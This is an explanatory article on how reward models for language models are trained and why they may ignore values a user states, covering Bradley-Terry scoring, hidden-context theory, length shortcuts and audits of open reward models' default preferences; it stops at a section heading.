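# Reward models that ignore the values and preferences a user states

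## How a reward model scores answers, and where a user's values could enter

A reward model scores or ranks answers to a prompt as a stand-in for human judgement. Developers use reward models to train language models, the systems that write the text in chatbots such as ChatGPT. Training requires judgements of far more answers than people could read, so developers collect a limited number of human judgements, fit a reward model to them and use it to score the rest. The policy is the language model that learns from these scores, or whose answers are filtered using them.

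Users often tell a chatbot what matters to them. One may write that he wants blunt criticism, another that religious duty comes before everything else in her life. These are stated values, which are values or preferences that a user gives explicitly in text the model can read, not ones a system infers from the user's history. A reward model also has default norms, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and a preferred style, which it applies when it has no user values to go on. The open question is how much stated values change a reward model's ranking of answers, and how much the default norms determine it regardless. A reward model is an unconditional scorer if its ranking does not depend at all on what the user stated. Training a chatbot against an unconditional scorer pushes it towards giving the same answer to every user who asks the same thing.

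### From comparisons to a score

A reward model is trained on preference data, in which each record holds a prompt, two answers to it and a label marking the answer that a person preferred. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-documented early case, InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built from GPT-3. Contractors first wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. Next, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model on every pair within each ranking (nine answers make 36 pairs). The fine-tuned GPT-3, called the policy, then answered customers' prompts, and the reward model gave each answer a numerical score. A reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for straying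 too far from the starting model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

A simpler way to use the scores is best-of-N, in which a developer samples N answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Developers can also combine the two uses. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a Llama model for Meta's chatbot by repeatedly sampling four answers and updating the model on the highest-scoring one.

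To get from labels to scores, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for comparing items in pairs. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, sets it out in the usual notation. The reward model assigns a number r(x, y) to an answer y given a prompt x. If two answers y1 and y2 receive the scores r1 and r2, then

P(y1 preferred to y2) = exp(r1) / (exp(r1) + exp(r2))

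Dividing top and bottom by exp(r1) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−(r1 − r2))), so the probability depends only on the gap between the scores. A gap of zero means even odds, a gap of 1 means a 73% chance that a person prefers the first answer, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the probabilities of the labelled choices as high as possible. The predicted probabilities can be fairly reliable on material similar to the training data. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic's reward models in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and found that the probabilities closely matched human choices for models trained only on helpfulness data, but were slightly too close to 50% for models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data. A cruder and more common measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of answer pairs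 in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer labelled correct.

The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so a user's statement can change both scores without changing the ranking. If a sentence about the user's faith adds five points to each answer's score, the predicted preference stays the same.

### Scalar, generative and implicit reward models

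A scalar reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. Developers usually make such a model from a language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next word with a layer that outputs a single value.

A generative reward model, also called LLM-as-a-judge, is a language model that judges answers in text. It reads the prompt and the candidate answers and picks the best one, sometimes after writing a critique. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that when the model writes a critique, the reasons for its judgement may be in the critique rather than in any number it computes.

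A system may also have no separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs. According to the literature review in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), methods of this family often treat the language model's own probabilities as an implicit reward. An answer's score is the log-probability the tuned model assigns to it minus the log-probability the starting model assigned, so answers that became more probable score higher. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, derived usable scores of this kind by comparing instruction-tuned models with their pretrained originals.

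These designs differ in how a developer can tell them about a user. A generative reward model takes instructions in plain words. For example, *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) generated data with a judge that was told to prefer answers with two named attributes. A scalar reward model accepts the same words as part of its input, but whether they change the score depends on what its training rewarded. With an implicit reward, the relevant text is whatever was in the policy's own context.

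### Where "helpful" and "harmless" come from

The usual default norms can be traced to Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), who proposed in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* that an AI system counts as aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) ranks this scheme among the most influential in the field. A helpful assistant makes a real attempt at the task, briefly and efficiently, and asks for details it lacks. An honest one gives accurate information and admits uncertainty. A harmless one avoids offence and discrimination and declines to assist with dangerous acts. Askell and her co-authors chose these words partly because they are easy to remember, and conceded that all three are somewhat subjective. They wrote that what counts as harmful varies between people and cultures and depends on who is using the assistant.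 They left responsibility for the definition with whoever deploys a system.

That concession is hard to reflect in a dataset. Anthropic next let crowdworkers decide for themselves what the words meant. Bai and colleagues asked workers in one task to pick the more helpful and honest of two answers, and in another to provoke the model into bad behaviour and pick the more harmful answer. The first round produced about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. Roughly 20 people supplied about 80% of the data. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers' choices only about 63% of the time. Reward models trained mainly on one quality did much worse than chance on the other, and the team trained its general-purpose reward models on a mixture of both.

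OpenAI gave its labelers more direction. It hired about 40 contractors after a screening test, wrote detailed instructions for them and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. The labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and most comparisons were judged by only one labeler to save money. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the model followed the preferences of these contractors, the researchers who instructed them and, through the choice of prompts, OpenAI's customers. The labelers wrote some of the prompts, but most came from customers. For customer prompts, the labelers could not see where an answer would appear and had to infer what the user wanted. Ouyang and colleagues suggested that later models might condition on the preferences of particular groups, but warned that someone would still have to choose the groups.

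Meta's 2025 pipeline is built similarly. Expert annotators follow set guidelines, and separate reward models score helpfulness and safety. Han and colleagues weighted the helpfulness model at 0.7 and the safety model at 0.3 in every training run. They added a third reward model, trained to predict whether a user would react to an answer with a heart emoji, and varied only its weight. The weights are the same for all users, so a person who would trade some caution for frankness, or the reverse, cannot change them.

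A reward model trained on pooled labels like these learns a compromise among the preferences of the people who supplied them. Its default norms also come partly from the pretrained base model, since Christian and colleagues found that the choice of base model affects the scores even when the preference data is identical.

### Where a stated value can appear

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, treat a prompt as a partial description of what the user intends, so the annotator has to guess the rest. They borrow a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen, who called a value judgement basic if it is meant to hold in all circumstances and non-basic otherwise. They consider many, perhaps most, preference labels non-basic. For example, the better reply to a medical question may depend on whether the person asking is a doctor.

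A user can state their values in the message itself ("I keep the Sabbath, so..."). The system prompt, which is the text a product places before the conversation, can also contain them, and some products copy a user's saved instructions there. Or the software can keep a separate user profile, a text that describes the user through stated values, demographic facts or past queries.

Any of these can reach the policy without reaching the reward model. In the standard definition, given in *Everyone Deserves A Reward* (2023), the reward model receives only the prompt and the response. Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025) use the same definition in *PersonalLLM* and observe that ordinary alignment training assumes uniform preferences across the population. Whether the reward model receives a user's stated values therefore depends on what the developer counts as the prompt. If the prompt includes the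 system prompt and the earlier conversation, the reward model receives values stated there, but not a profile stored in another database. Meta's emoji-predicting reward model, for instance, was trained on up to ten turns of conversation, the latest message and the answer. Its input included values the user mentioned within those turns, but not values mentioned much earlier or saved in a settings page.

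Some developers give the reward model more context. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), on an open-weight Chinese language model, describes a single reward model that receives a different system prompt for each kind of preference data. These prompts distinguish fields of use, not individual people. In *Teaching Language Models to Evolve with Users* (2025), the reward model scores each answer against a profile of one user, but the system infers that profile from the dialogue, and the reward also requires the answer to pass five general checks, such as relevance and informativeness. A reward model can therefore accept context without ever having been trained on users who state their values. Open datasets contained few such examples in 2024. Pitis and colleagues knew of one earlier preference dataset that included contexts, and its preferences with context correlated highly with those without.

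### Three ways for a stated value to have no effect

Suppose a user asks for advice because her sister is getting married abroad on the weekend of a religious festival where the user has promised to serve. Answer A recommends going to the wedding and explains how to find a replacement and apologise to the congregation. Answer B recommends keeping the promise and explains how to break the news to her sister early and arrange a celebration with her afterwards. Both answers are polite, practical and safe, and they are the same length.

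B is the better answer for a user who has said that religious duty comes first, and A is better for one who has said that family comes first. A and B form a reversal pair, meaning two answers to one prompt whose correct ranking flips between two opposed user statements. Suppose a scalar reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1 when it has no information about the user. It could go wrong for the religious user in any of the following ways.

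*The values are not supplied.* The user entered her priorities in the app's settings months ago. The policy receives them, but the reward model receives only her question and the two answers, so A wins by 2 to 1. A better reward model would not help, because its input would be the same for a user with the opposite priorities. The pipeline needs to be changed so that the reward model receives her priorities too.

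*The user states her values, but the ranking does not change.* She opens her message by saying that religious duty comes first for her, directly before she asks her question. The scores may change, say to 3 for A and 2 for B, but the gap is still 1 and A still ranks higher.

*The reward model misses the relevant value among much other text.* It receives a long profile covering her diet, her work, her views on immigration, her trust in strangers and the tone she likes, with one line about religious duty somewhere in the middle. A again scores higher. But the reward model can apply the value when that line stands alone. When a researcher deletes the rest of the profile, the scores become 1 for A and 2.5 for B, an 82% preference for B.

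Only the deletion can distinguish the last two cases. Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) built this comparison into *EVALUESTEER*, a benchmark that tests both scalar and generative reward models on questions such as whether family is important. They present each pair of answers with no information about the user, with a full profile of about 200 value statements drawn from the World Values Survey, and with only the statements relevant to the question. They kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1, acting as judge, always chose correctly from the relevant statements alone. This limits what the benchmark can show, because it excludes cases in which that judge failed to follow a clearly stated value.

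Pitis and colleagues offer a mathematical version of the same separation. Let c be the user's true context, here the priority of religious duty, and let Δ(c) be the true difference in worth between the two answers for her. Let D(c) be the difference that the reward model would estimate if it worked from c. If it works instead from some other assumed context c′, its estimate is D(c′), and the error obeys

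|Δ(c) − D(c′)| ≤ |Δ(c) − D(c)| + |D(c) − D(c′)|

The term |Δ(c) − D(c)| is the error that remains when the reward model has the right context, as when a user plainly states a value and the ranking doesn't change. The term |D(c) − D(c′)| is the error from using the wrong context. It covers cases where the value never reaches the reward model. It also fits cases where the value is lost in a long profile, since the reward model then scores answers as though the user were someone else.

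*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) instead proposes that a given answer to a given question should receive the same score whoever the user is. Its user descriptions are psychological, such as a person in distress. The paper's concern is reasonable, since a reward model that lowers an answer's score because the reader is distressed is scoring the reader rather than the answer. The paper also found that such descriptions pushed the scores of different reward models in opposite directions, so a change in score doesn't prove that a reward model has applied anyone's values. The standard seems right for questions of fact. But for the wedding question, it would require an unconditional scorer, and one of the two users would always get the worse answer.

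An unconditional scorer can still often pick the answer a user prefers, because much of what individuals want is what nearly everyone wants. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) judges answers by personal rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria an answer should meet, and reward models beat chance on it without seeing any user profile. The paper attributes this to overlap between the personal criteria and general ones such as clear structure and constructive framing. High pairwise accuracy is therefore weak evidence of steerability, which is how far a reward model's ranking moves towards a user's values when it is given them. Reversal pairs, where two users rank the same two answers in opposite order, are a stricter test because an unconditional scorer that gets one user's ranking right must get the other's wrong.

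## Theory: why training on pooled preferences can leave stated values without effect

A reward model can rank a reversal pair correctly for both users only if its scores depend on what each user stated. Write x for the prompt, u for the user's statement and y for an answer. Any score then splits into two parts:

r(x, u, y) = f(x, y) + g(x, u, y)

Here f(x, y) is the score the answer receives when the user has stated nothing, and g(x, u, y) is the amount that the statement adds or takes away. For two answers A and B, the difference in score is

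r(x, u, A) − r(x, u, B) = [f(x, A) − f(x, B)] + [g(x, u, A) − g(x, u, B)]

The first bracket, the default gap, is the same for every user who asks the question. The second bracket, the shift, is the only term that can differ between those users. To reverse a ranking, the shift has to have the opposite sign to the default gap and be larger in magnitude.

In the wedding example, the default gap was 1 in favour of A, and the religious user's priority, when it stood alone, shifted it by −2.5. A shift of −0.7 would have left A ahead by 0.3, lowering the predicted probability of preferring A from 73% to 57% without changing the ranking.

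Training pushes a reward model towards a shift only if the labels vary with the statement. Suppose a developer puts a statement in front of every prompt, but the annotators choose between answers just as they would without it. For any prompt and pair, the share of labels that favour A is then the same under every statement. The Bradley-Terry loss, which training minimises, is lowest when the predicted probability that A is preferred equals that share. The best-fitting reward model therefore has the same gap under every statement, and the shift is zero.

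The same conclusion follows from information theory. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) show in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* that minimising this loss maximises a lower bound on the mutual information between the label and the reward model's input, which is how much the input reveals about the label. A user's statement can add only what it reveals about the label beyond what the prompt and the answers already reveal, so it adds nothing when labels do not vary with it.

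### Hidden context

Most preference data contains no statement of the annotator's values at all. Suppose that 100 annotators compare two replies to someone who wants comments on a short story. Reply *a* lists the faults bluntly, and reply *b* softens them with praise. Seventy annotators prefer *b* and thirty prefer *a*, each because of what they value in criticism, but the dataset records only their choices. Let d be the reward gap r(x, b) − r(x, a), and let σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)) be the predicted probability that a person prefers *b*. The average loss is

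L(d) = −0.7 ln σ(d) − 0.3 ln(1 − σ(d))

Its slope is σ(d) − 0.7, which reaches zero when σ(d) = 0.7, so the fitted gap is

d = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

The 70% figure is accurate for an annotator drawn at random. But the reward model makes the same prediction for each individual, so it ranks *b* first for all 100 people, including the 30 who want bluntness. Its pairwise accuracy is 100% for the majority and 0% for the minority, and optimising against its scores pushes a policy towards writing *b* for everyone. The fitted gap would also be 0.85 if all 100 annotators were undecided and each had a 70% chance of choosing *b*, so a single score cannot show whether the annotators disagree with each other or are each undecided.

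Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat the missing values as one kind of hidden context, which is any information that affects annotators' choices but is not an input to the reward model. Other kinds include the instructions an annotator was following and random slips of judgement. They proved that when hidden context is present, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the probability that it beats another possible answer, averaged over those other answers and all annotators.

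The Borda count can disagree with the majority. Suppose there is a third reply, *c*, and 60% of annotators rank the replies *a*, *b*, *c*, while 40% rank them *b*, *c*, *a*. Most annotators prefer *a* to *b*. But *a* wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other replies, while *b* wins 40% against *a* and 100% against *c*, an average of 70%, so the reward model gives *b* the highest score. Without *c* in the data, the model would rank *a* first.

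The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random from all possible answers, and a reward function free to take any shape. Real training doesn't meet these conditions, because developers collect a few answers to each prompt and a neural network has to generalise from one prompt to the next. The result is best read as describing the target of pooled training, and a particular reward model may depart from it.

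Siththaranjan and colleagues also checked the theorem in a small simulation. The options were numbers between 0 and 1. Options below 0.8 were worth their own value, and the rest were worth either double their value or nothing, depending on a hidden coin toss. The learned scores closely followed each option's Borda count rather than its average worth. For instance, option 0.9 is worth 0.9 on average but wins only about half of its comparisons. Option 0.7 wins about 80% and so has the higher Borda count.

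The two measures differ because a comparison records which answer a person prefers but not how much the choice matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a college-admissions chatbot. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose one unit of value by reading about the grant and 20% gain ten. Mentioning the grant is then worth 1.2 units per user on average, but 80% of the labels favour leaving it out.

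Pooled training can sometimes recover the ranking of answers by average value, such as when disagreement amounts to the same kind of independent random noise for every answer. But Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover it from comparisons alone. They also caution against treating average value as the obvious standard, because it can give great weight to people with the most extreme preferences.

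Researchers can measure the effect of hidden context in preference data. Using Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that output a mean and a variance for each answer instead of a single number. From these outputs they computed r², the share of the variation in an answer's worth that the visible text accounts for. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. A second version of the method gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41, so the drop on combined data is better supported than any single value.

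The hidden variable in this test was the labelling instruction, which is simpler than a person's values. The method can flag answers that people are likely to disagree on, but it still gives every user the same mean and variance, so it doesn't make a reward model steerable.

All of these results concern values that were missing from the input during training. If a user later writes "please be blunt" in the prompt, the input does include the value, but the training labels contained no evidence about how to apply it. Whether the reward model responds to the request then depends on how the model generalises, which the theorem does not cover.

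### When a statement rarely changes the label

A developer could add statements of values and preferences to the training data, but this may achieve little if the statements seldom change which answer the annotator prefers. Suppose that every record includes a statement, but that in 95% of records the annotator still prefers the answer most people would. In the other 5%, the statement reverses the label. A reward model that ignores every statement gets those 5% wrong but can get the rest right, so it loses at most five points of pairwise accuracy.

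Noise in the labels further reduces how much accuracy a reward model loses by ignoring users' statements. If labels match the annotators' real preferences only 80% of the time, a reward model that perfectly applies every statement agrees with 80% of the labels, while one that ignores every statement agrees with 77%.

Using the statement still lowers the loss, though by less. If every pair is equally prone to flips, a reward model that ignores the statements settles at a default gap of ln(0.95 / 0.05) ≈ 2.94 and an average loss of about 0.20. Perfect use of the statements would bring the loss close to zero. In the 70/30 example, the loss from not knowing the annotators' values is about 0.61, so learning to use those values would reduce the loss by about three times as much.

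The statement must also shift the gap by more than 2.94 to reverse the ranking, compared with 0.85 when opinion divides 70 to 30. A flexible enough model would learn this shift given unlimited data, but a real model has to learn it from one record in twenty.

Pitis and colleagues found a similar pattern in Preference Bench, a set of 1,998 synthetic comparisons that each come with a written context. Without the context, the nine models they tested agreed with between 80% and 95% of the labels. Adding it never raised a model's agreement by more than 2.2 percentage points. Prometheus 2, a judge fine-tuned on data of the same kind, went from 95.0% to 95.1%. From these results alone, a developer could barely distinguish a judge that applies the context from one that ignores it.

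### Shortcuts that bypass the prompt

A reward model may be able to predict labels without even using the question. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dataset in which the longer answer is preferred 80% of the time. A reward model can reach 80% accuracy on it by counting words. In the paper's terms, a preference can come from the contextual signal, which is how well an answer meets the need expressed in the prompt, or from a context-free artefact, which is a feature of the answers alone, such as length, bold type or a stock opening phrase.

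Liu and colleagues proved that ordinary training cannot always determine whether an artefact affects the label. Their proof takes the extreme case in which the artefact and the contextual signal are perfectly correlated. A model can then move weight from one to the other without changing any prediction, so nobody can tell from the data which one the annotators responded to. The proof shows only that this confusion is possible, and how common it is depends on the dataset. In their 700,000 training comparisons, the preferred answer was the longer one about 60% of the time.

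They give two reasons why the problem is hard to avoid with preference data. Both answers in a pair normally address the prompt, so a reward model rarely has to check whether an answer is relevant. Developers also cannot list every artefact in advance to correct for it.

Liu and colleagues therefore added comparisons with answers borrowed from other prompts. They labeled an answer written for the prompt as better than a borrowed one, and two borrowed answers as tied. This assumes that even an answer the annotators rejected is acceptable for its own prompt. Accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. The gains came on difficult chat questions and safety, while accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

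The borrowed answers train a reward model to check the topic but not to apply the user's values. Checking the topic doesn't help the model choose between the answers in a reversal pair, because both are on topic. A model could get every added comparison right and still ignore the user's stated priorities.

Length is an artefact only if nobody has asked for a particular length. When a user wants short answers, length is part of the contextual signal. Li and colleagues train a reward model whose internal representation carries as little information as possible about selected attributes, including length and formatting. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* likewise treats length as irrelevant to the reward. These methods suit a developer who wants to remove a bias that no user asked for, but if a user has asked for brevity, they could remove information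 that the reward model needs.

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) attribute reward models' neglect of prompts to the structure of preference data. The same pair of answers seldom appears under more than one prompt, so a reward model can widen the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores on every training pair without using the prompt. Mao and colleagues split the score into a prompt-free reward, which depends only on the answer, and a prompt-related reward, which depends on both the prompt and the answer.

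The prompt-free reward is one part of f(x, y). If it dominates the score, the reward model is close to an unconditional scorer, because the whole prompt has little influence, including any statement of the user's values. But a reward model may be unaffected by such a statement even when its score depends closely on the user's question.

The prompt-free reward is hard to measure because averaging an answer's score over many prompts can mislead. Mao and colleagues give a counterexample. Suppose the first answer scores a million on one prompt in a thousand and zero on the others, while the second scores zero on that prompt and one on the others. The first answer averages 1,000 and the second 0.999, yet the second scores higher on 99.9% of prompts. Only the gap between two answers to the same prompt matters, so scores under different prompts have no common scale.

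Mao and colleagues instead average predicted preferences. They define the prompt-free gap as the number that must be subtracted from the reward gap under every prompt to make the average predicted preference 50%.

They then tested an open reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B, on two datasets it had been trained on. When they replaced the prompts with randomly chosen ones, the reward gaps between answers stayed centred on their original values. This is weaker evidence of a fault than it may seem, because neither answer is relevant to an unrelated prompt, and a reward model might reasonably still favour the better-written one.

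Mao and colleagues' experiment with reversed labels is closer to the case of stated preferences, because the correct label depends on an explicit request in the prompt. They took comparisons from SHP, a public dataset, and added copies with the labels switched. If the preferred answer had been the longer one, the copy's prompt also asked for a response "as short as possible", which made the shorter answer correct. Otherwise, it asked for a response as long as possible.

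A small Llama model trained in the ordinary way on this mixture still relied mainly on the prompt-free part, which now gave higher scores to the answers the original annotators had rejected. Its accuracy on RewardBench was 46.4%, against 52.0% for a model trained only on the original comparisons. When Mao and colleagues prioritised pairs with small prompt-free gaps during training, accuracy recovered to 51.6%.

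Training therefore builds a shift only if the labels vary with the user's words, and even then it may not. The experiment used a model with only about a billion parameters, and its requests were two fixed sentences. RewardBench measures general accuracy, so the drop does not show how often the model failed to follow the requests about length.

Mao and colleagues analyse only scalar reward models and acknowledge that a simple sum may not fit all of them. They suggest that a generative reward model, which takes in the prompt and both answers together, may rely less on prompt-free preferences. They could not analyse DPO-style implicit rewards in this way because these were too unstable when prompts were swapped.

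### What an unconditional scorer must get on a test

An unconditional scorer judges each reversal pair correctly under one statement and incorrectly under the other, so its pairwise accuracy is exactly 50% and it never gets both judgements right. Random guessing also averages 50%, but it gets both right on a quarter of the pairs. Counting the pairs with two correct judgements therefore distinguishes a fixed ranking from random guessing.

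Pairwise accuracy alone still puts limits on that count. Let J be the share of pairs with both judgements right and W the share with both wrong. Then

J − W = 2 × accuracy − 1

A reward model that gets 75% of judgements right on reversal pairs gets both judgements right on at least half and at most three quarters of the pairs.

Some tests use more answers, such as *RMGAP* (2026), which matches each prompt with four style profiles and four responses. Suppose that each of four statements favours a different answer, and that a test compares the favoured answer with each of the other three. An unconditional scorer ranks the four answers in the same order whatever the statement. It gets all three comparisons right when the statement favours its top-ranked answer, and two, one and none right when the statement favours its second, third and fourth. That makes 6 out of 12, or 50%. If the scorer must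 instead pick the best of the four answers, it always picks the same one and is right for one statement in four, or 25%.

| Test | Unconditional scorer | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal pair, each judgement counted separately | 50% | 50% |
| Reversal pair, both judgements right | 0% | 25% |
| Four answers, favoured answer against each of the others | 50% | 50% |
| Four answers, favoured answer picked as best | 25% | 25% |

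These figures assume that the scorer never gives two answers the same score and that the test uses every statement equally often. If 70% of a test's statements favour the default answer, an unconditional scorer that scores that answer higher is right 70% of the time. If a test draws one statement at random for each pair, the result also varies by chance, with a standard error of about 1.6 points around 50% for 1,000 pairs.

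Pitis and colleagues built a set of reversal pairs, called Reasonable Preference Reversal, and tested nine models on it without context. Accuracy ranged from 49% to 52%, close to the calculated value. The same models had scored at least 80% on Preference Bench, also without context. The scores differ because the default answer is usually correct in Preference Bench but is correct only half the time in a balanced set of reversals.

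### The size of the shift in real reward models

None of these arguments establishes how large the shift is in reward models used in practice. A reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model, which can already interpret a request for bluntness. Preference data without stated values or preferences does not directly train it to use or suppress that ability. Some ordinary prompts also contain explicit requests, such as a word limit, and annotators may favour the answer that complies. A reward model could learn from these cases to favour answers that fit the prompt, including any values stated there, or it could learn only to check word limits.

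Whether a stated value reverses a ranking also depends on the pair of answers. If the statement shifts the score gap by one point in favour of the lower-scored answer, the ranking reverses only if the default gap was less than one point. The same reward model can therefore look steerable when the answers are closely matched and unsteerable when one fits the default norms much better. A test that records only rankings will miss shifts too small to reverse them, so researchers also need to measure how far the scores move.

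Prometheus 2 illustrates how hard it is to predict from training data alone whether a model will use written context. Context barely helped it on Preference Bench, which resembles its training data, but Pitis and colleagues found that a one-sentence criterion raised its accuracy on the reversal pairs from 50% to 80%. The model had learned to use context, or kept the ability from pretraining, even though its training did little to encourage this.

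## Audits: what reward models prefer when no user values are given

An audit of a reward model records f(x, y), the score the model gives an answer when it has no information about the user. Developers describe the default norms as helpfulness and harmlessness, but audits of open reward models have also found preferences for certain values, a positive tone, common words and particular ways of refusing. Some of these defaults suit certain users better than others. Ghate and colleagues, for instance, found that reward models lean towards secular and self-expression values, and Elle found that their opinions match those of some demographic groups better than others.

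### Scoring every one-word answer

One way to audit a reward model is to ask a question that a single word can answer and score every possible reply. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and paired it with every token in each model's vocabulary. A token is a unit of text such as a word, part of a word, an emoji or a fragment of code. Meta's Llama 3 language models have about 128,000 tokens, and Google's Gemma 2 models have about 256,000. Because the researchers tested every token, they didn't have to guess in advance which answers would be revealing.

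One audit covered ten open reward models with between 2 and 27 billion parameters, nine of them from the top twenty on RewardBench. Two models from the same developer gave quite different results. The one built on Gemma scored variations of "love" highest, followed by words such as "wonder" and "hope". The one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest and also gave high scores to "opportunity" and "discovery". The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to stray pieces of code.

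The researchers suggested that the first set of low scores came from harmlessness training and the second from helpfulness training. They later noted that the developer used the same preference data for both models, which makes this explanation less likely.

Christian and colleagues compared the models with people using data from EloEverything, a website where visitors see two items taken from Wikipedia and choose which they rank higher. The site had collected 1.8 million comparisons from about 12,500 users. The researchers asked each reward model what single thing, person or concept is the greatest ever, and had it score the site's items as answers. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average was 0.29 between models and people, meaning they agreed on roughly 65% of pairs, and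 0.55 between one model and another, or roughly 78% of pairs.

People ranked "Universe" first, but its average rank across the models was 320. "Technology" ranked about 48th for people and 634th for the models. The top item was "Unconditional love" for five of the ten models, "Sports bra" for one, and the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* for another.

The gap between models and people is hard to interpret because EloEverything's users are volunteers who may not represent the public, they see pictures, and the question "which do you rank higher?" is vague. The disagreement among the models is stronger evidence, since they all scored the same items as answers to the same question. A developer who swaps one highly rated reward model for another may therefore unintentionally change the default norms.

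### Preferences inherited from the base model

In their 2026 study of inherited value biases, Christian and colleagues tested whether the difference between "love" and "freedom" came from the pretrained base model. They wrote 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst, and compared how ten reward models ranked words from a psychologists' dictionary of two broad dimensions of value. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as "success" and "skills", and communion covers relationships, with words such as "love" and "friends".

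For a question about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for a question about the worst thing, as expected if the scores reflect values rather than just a tendency to favour certain words. The differences were medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations).

A Llama-based model preferred agency only relative to a Gemma-based one. On average, the Llama-based model's ten highest-scoring tokens included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. The Gemma-based model's included five communion words and no agency words.

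A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less consistent results. When the question asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. When the question asked for the worst thing, only the difference for care clearly reversed. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher under both questions, so those differences may partly be about the words themselves rather than the values they name.

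The researchers next looked for the same difference in the base models. These models don't output scores, but the difference between two models' log-probabilities can serve as an implicit reward, as it does in DPO. The reason lies in the mathematics of RLHF and its penalty for straying from the starting model π₁. The ideal result of training is a model π₂ with

π₂(y | x) = π₁(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x)

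Here β sets how strongly the reward changes the model, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = [log π₂(y | x) − log π₁(y | x) + log Z(x)] / β

Since Z(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, the difference in log-probabilities alone determines how the reward ranks the answers. The formula also applies when neither model was trained from the other. For example, a researcher can treat Llama as if it were a tuned version of Gemma and calculate the reward that would have produced the change.

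The raw difference in log probabilities can be large even for tokens that neither model would ever write. If Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 10% and Llama gives it 40%, the difference is ln 4, or about 1.4. If a meaningless token has a probability of one in a trillion under Gemma and one in a billion under Llama, the difference is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied each difference by the token's average probability under the two models, which gives "Freedom" a score of about 0.35 and the meaningless token a score of practically zero.

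To check the measure, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "tradition". When they compared this copy with the original, the ten words received the ten highest scores.

They then compared small versions of Gemma and Llama on the "greatest thing" prompt. Of the 85,517 tokens they scored, "Freedom" came first, meaning it most distinguished Llama from Gemma, and "Love" came second to last, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models they tested, and the gap generally grew with model size. The pretrained models' word probabilities showed the same split between agency and communion, so the difference existed before anyone tuned these models to follow instructions or used them to build a reward model.

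To test whether preference training could remove the gap between Llama and Gemma, the researchers trained their own reward models from both, with identical data and settings, and tested them at intervals. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. In runs with different amounts of data, the two families came close together only with roughly 100,000 comparisons or more.

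More training data did not always remove the differences. A reward model built on Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models, preferred communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and it still differed from the Llama-based one at the largest data size the researchers tried. Another developer's Llama-based and Gemma-based models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons. However, that developer's method deliberately preserves some of the base model's abilities and may preserve its biases too.

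These controlled runs are the best evidence that a default norm can come from something other than the annotators' preferences. They used models of only 2 to 3 billion parameters and one-word answers, so they do not show how large the effect is when a reward model compares two pages of advice.

### Familiar words, eloquence and a positive tone

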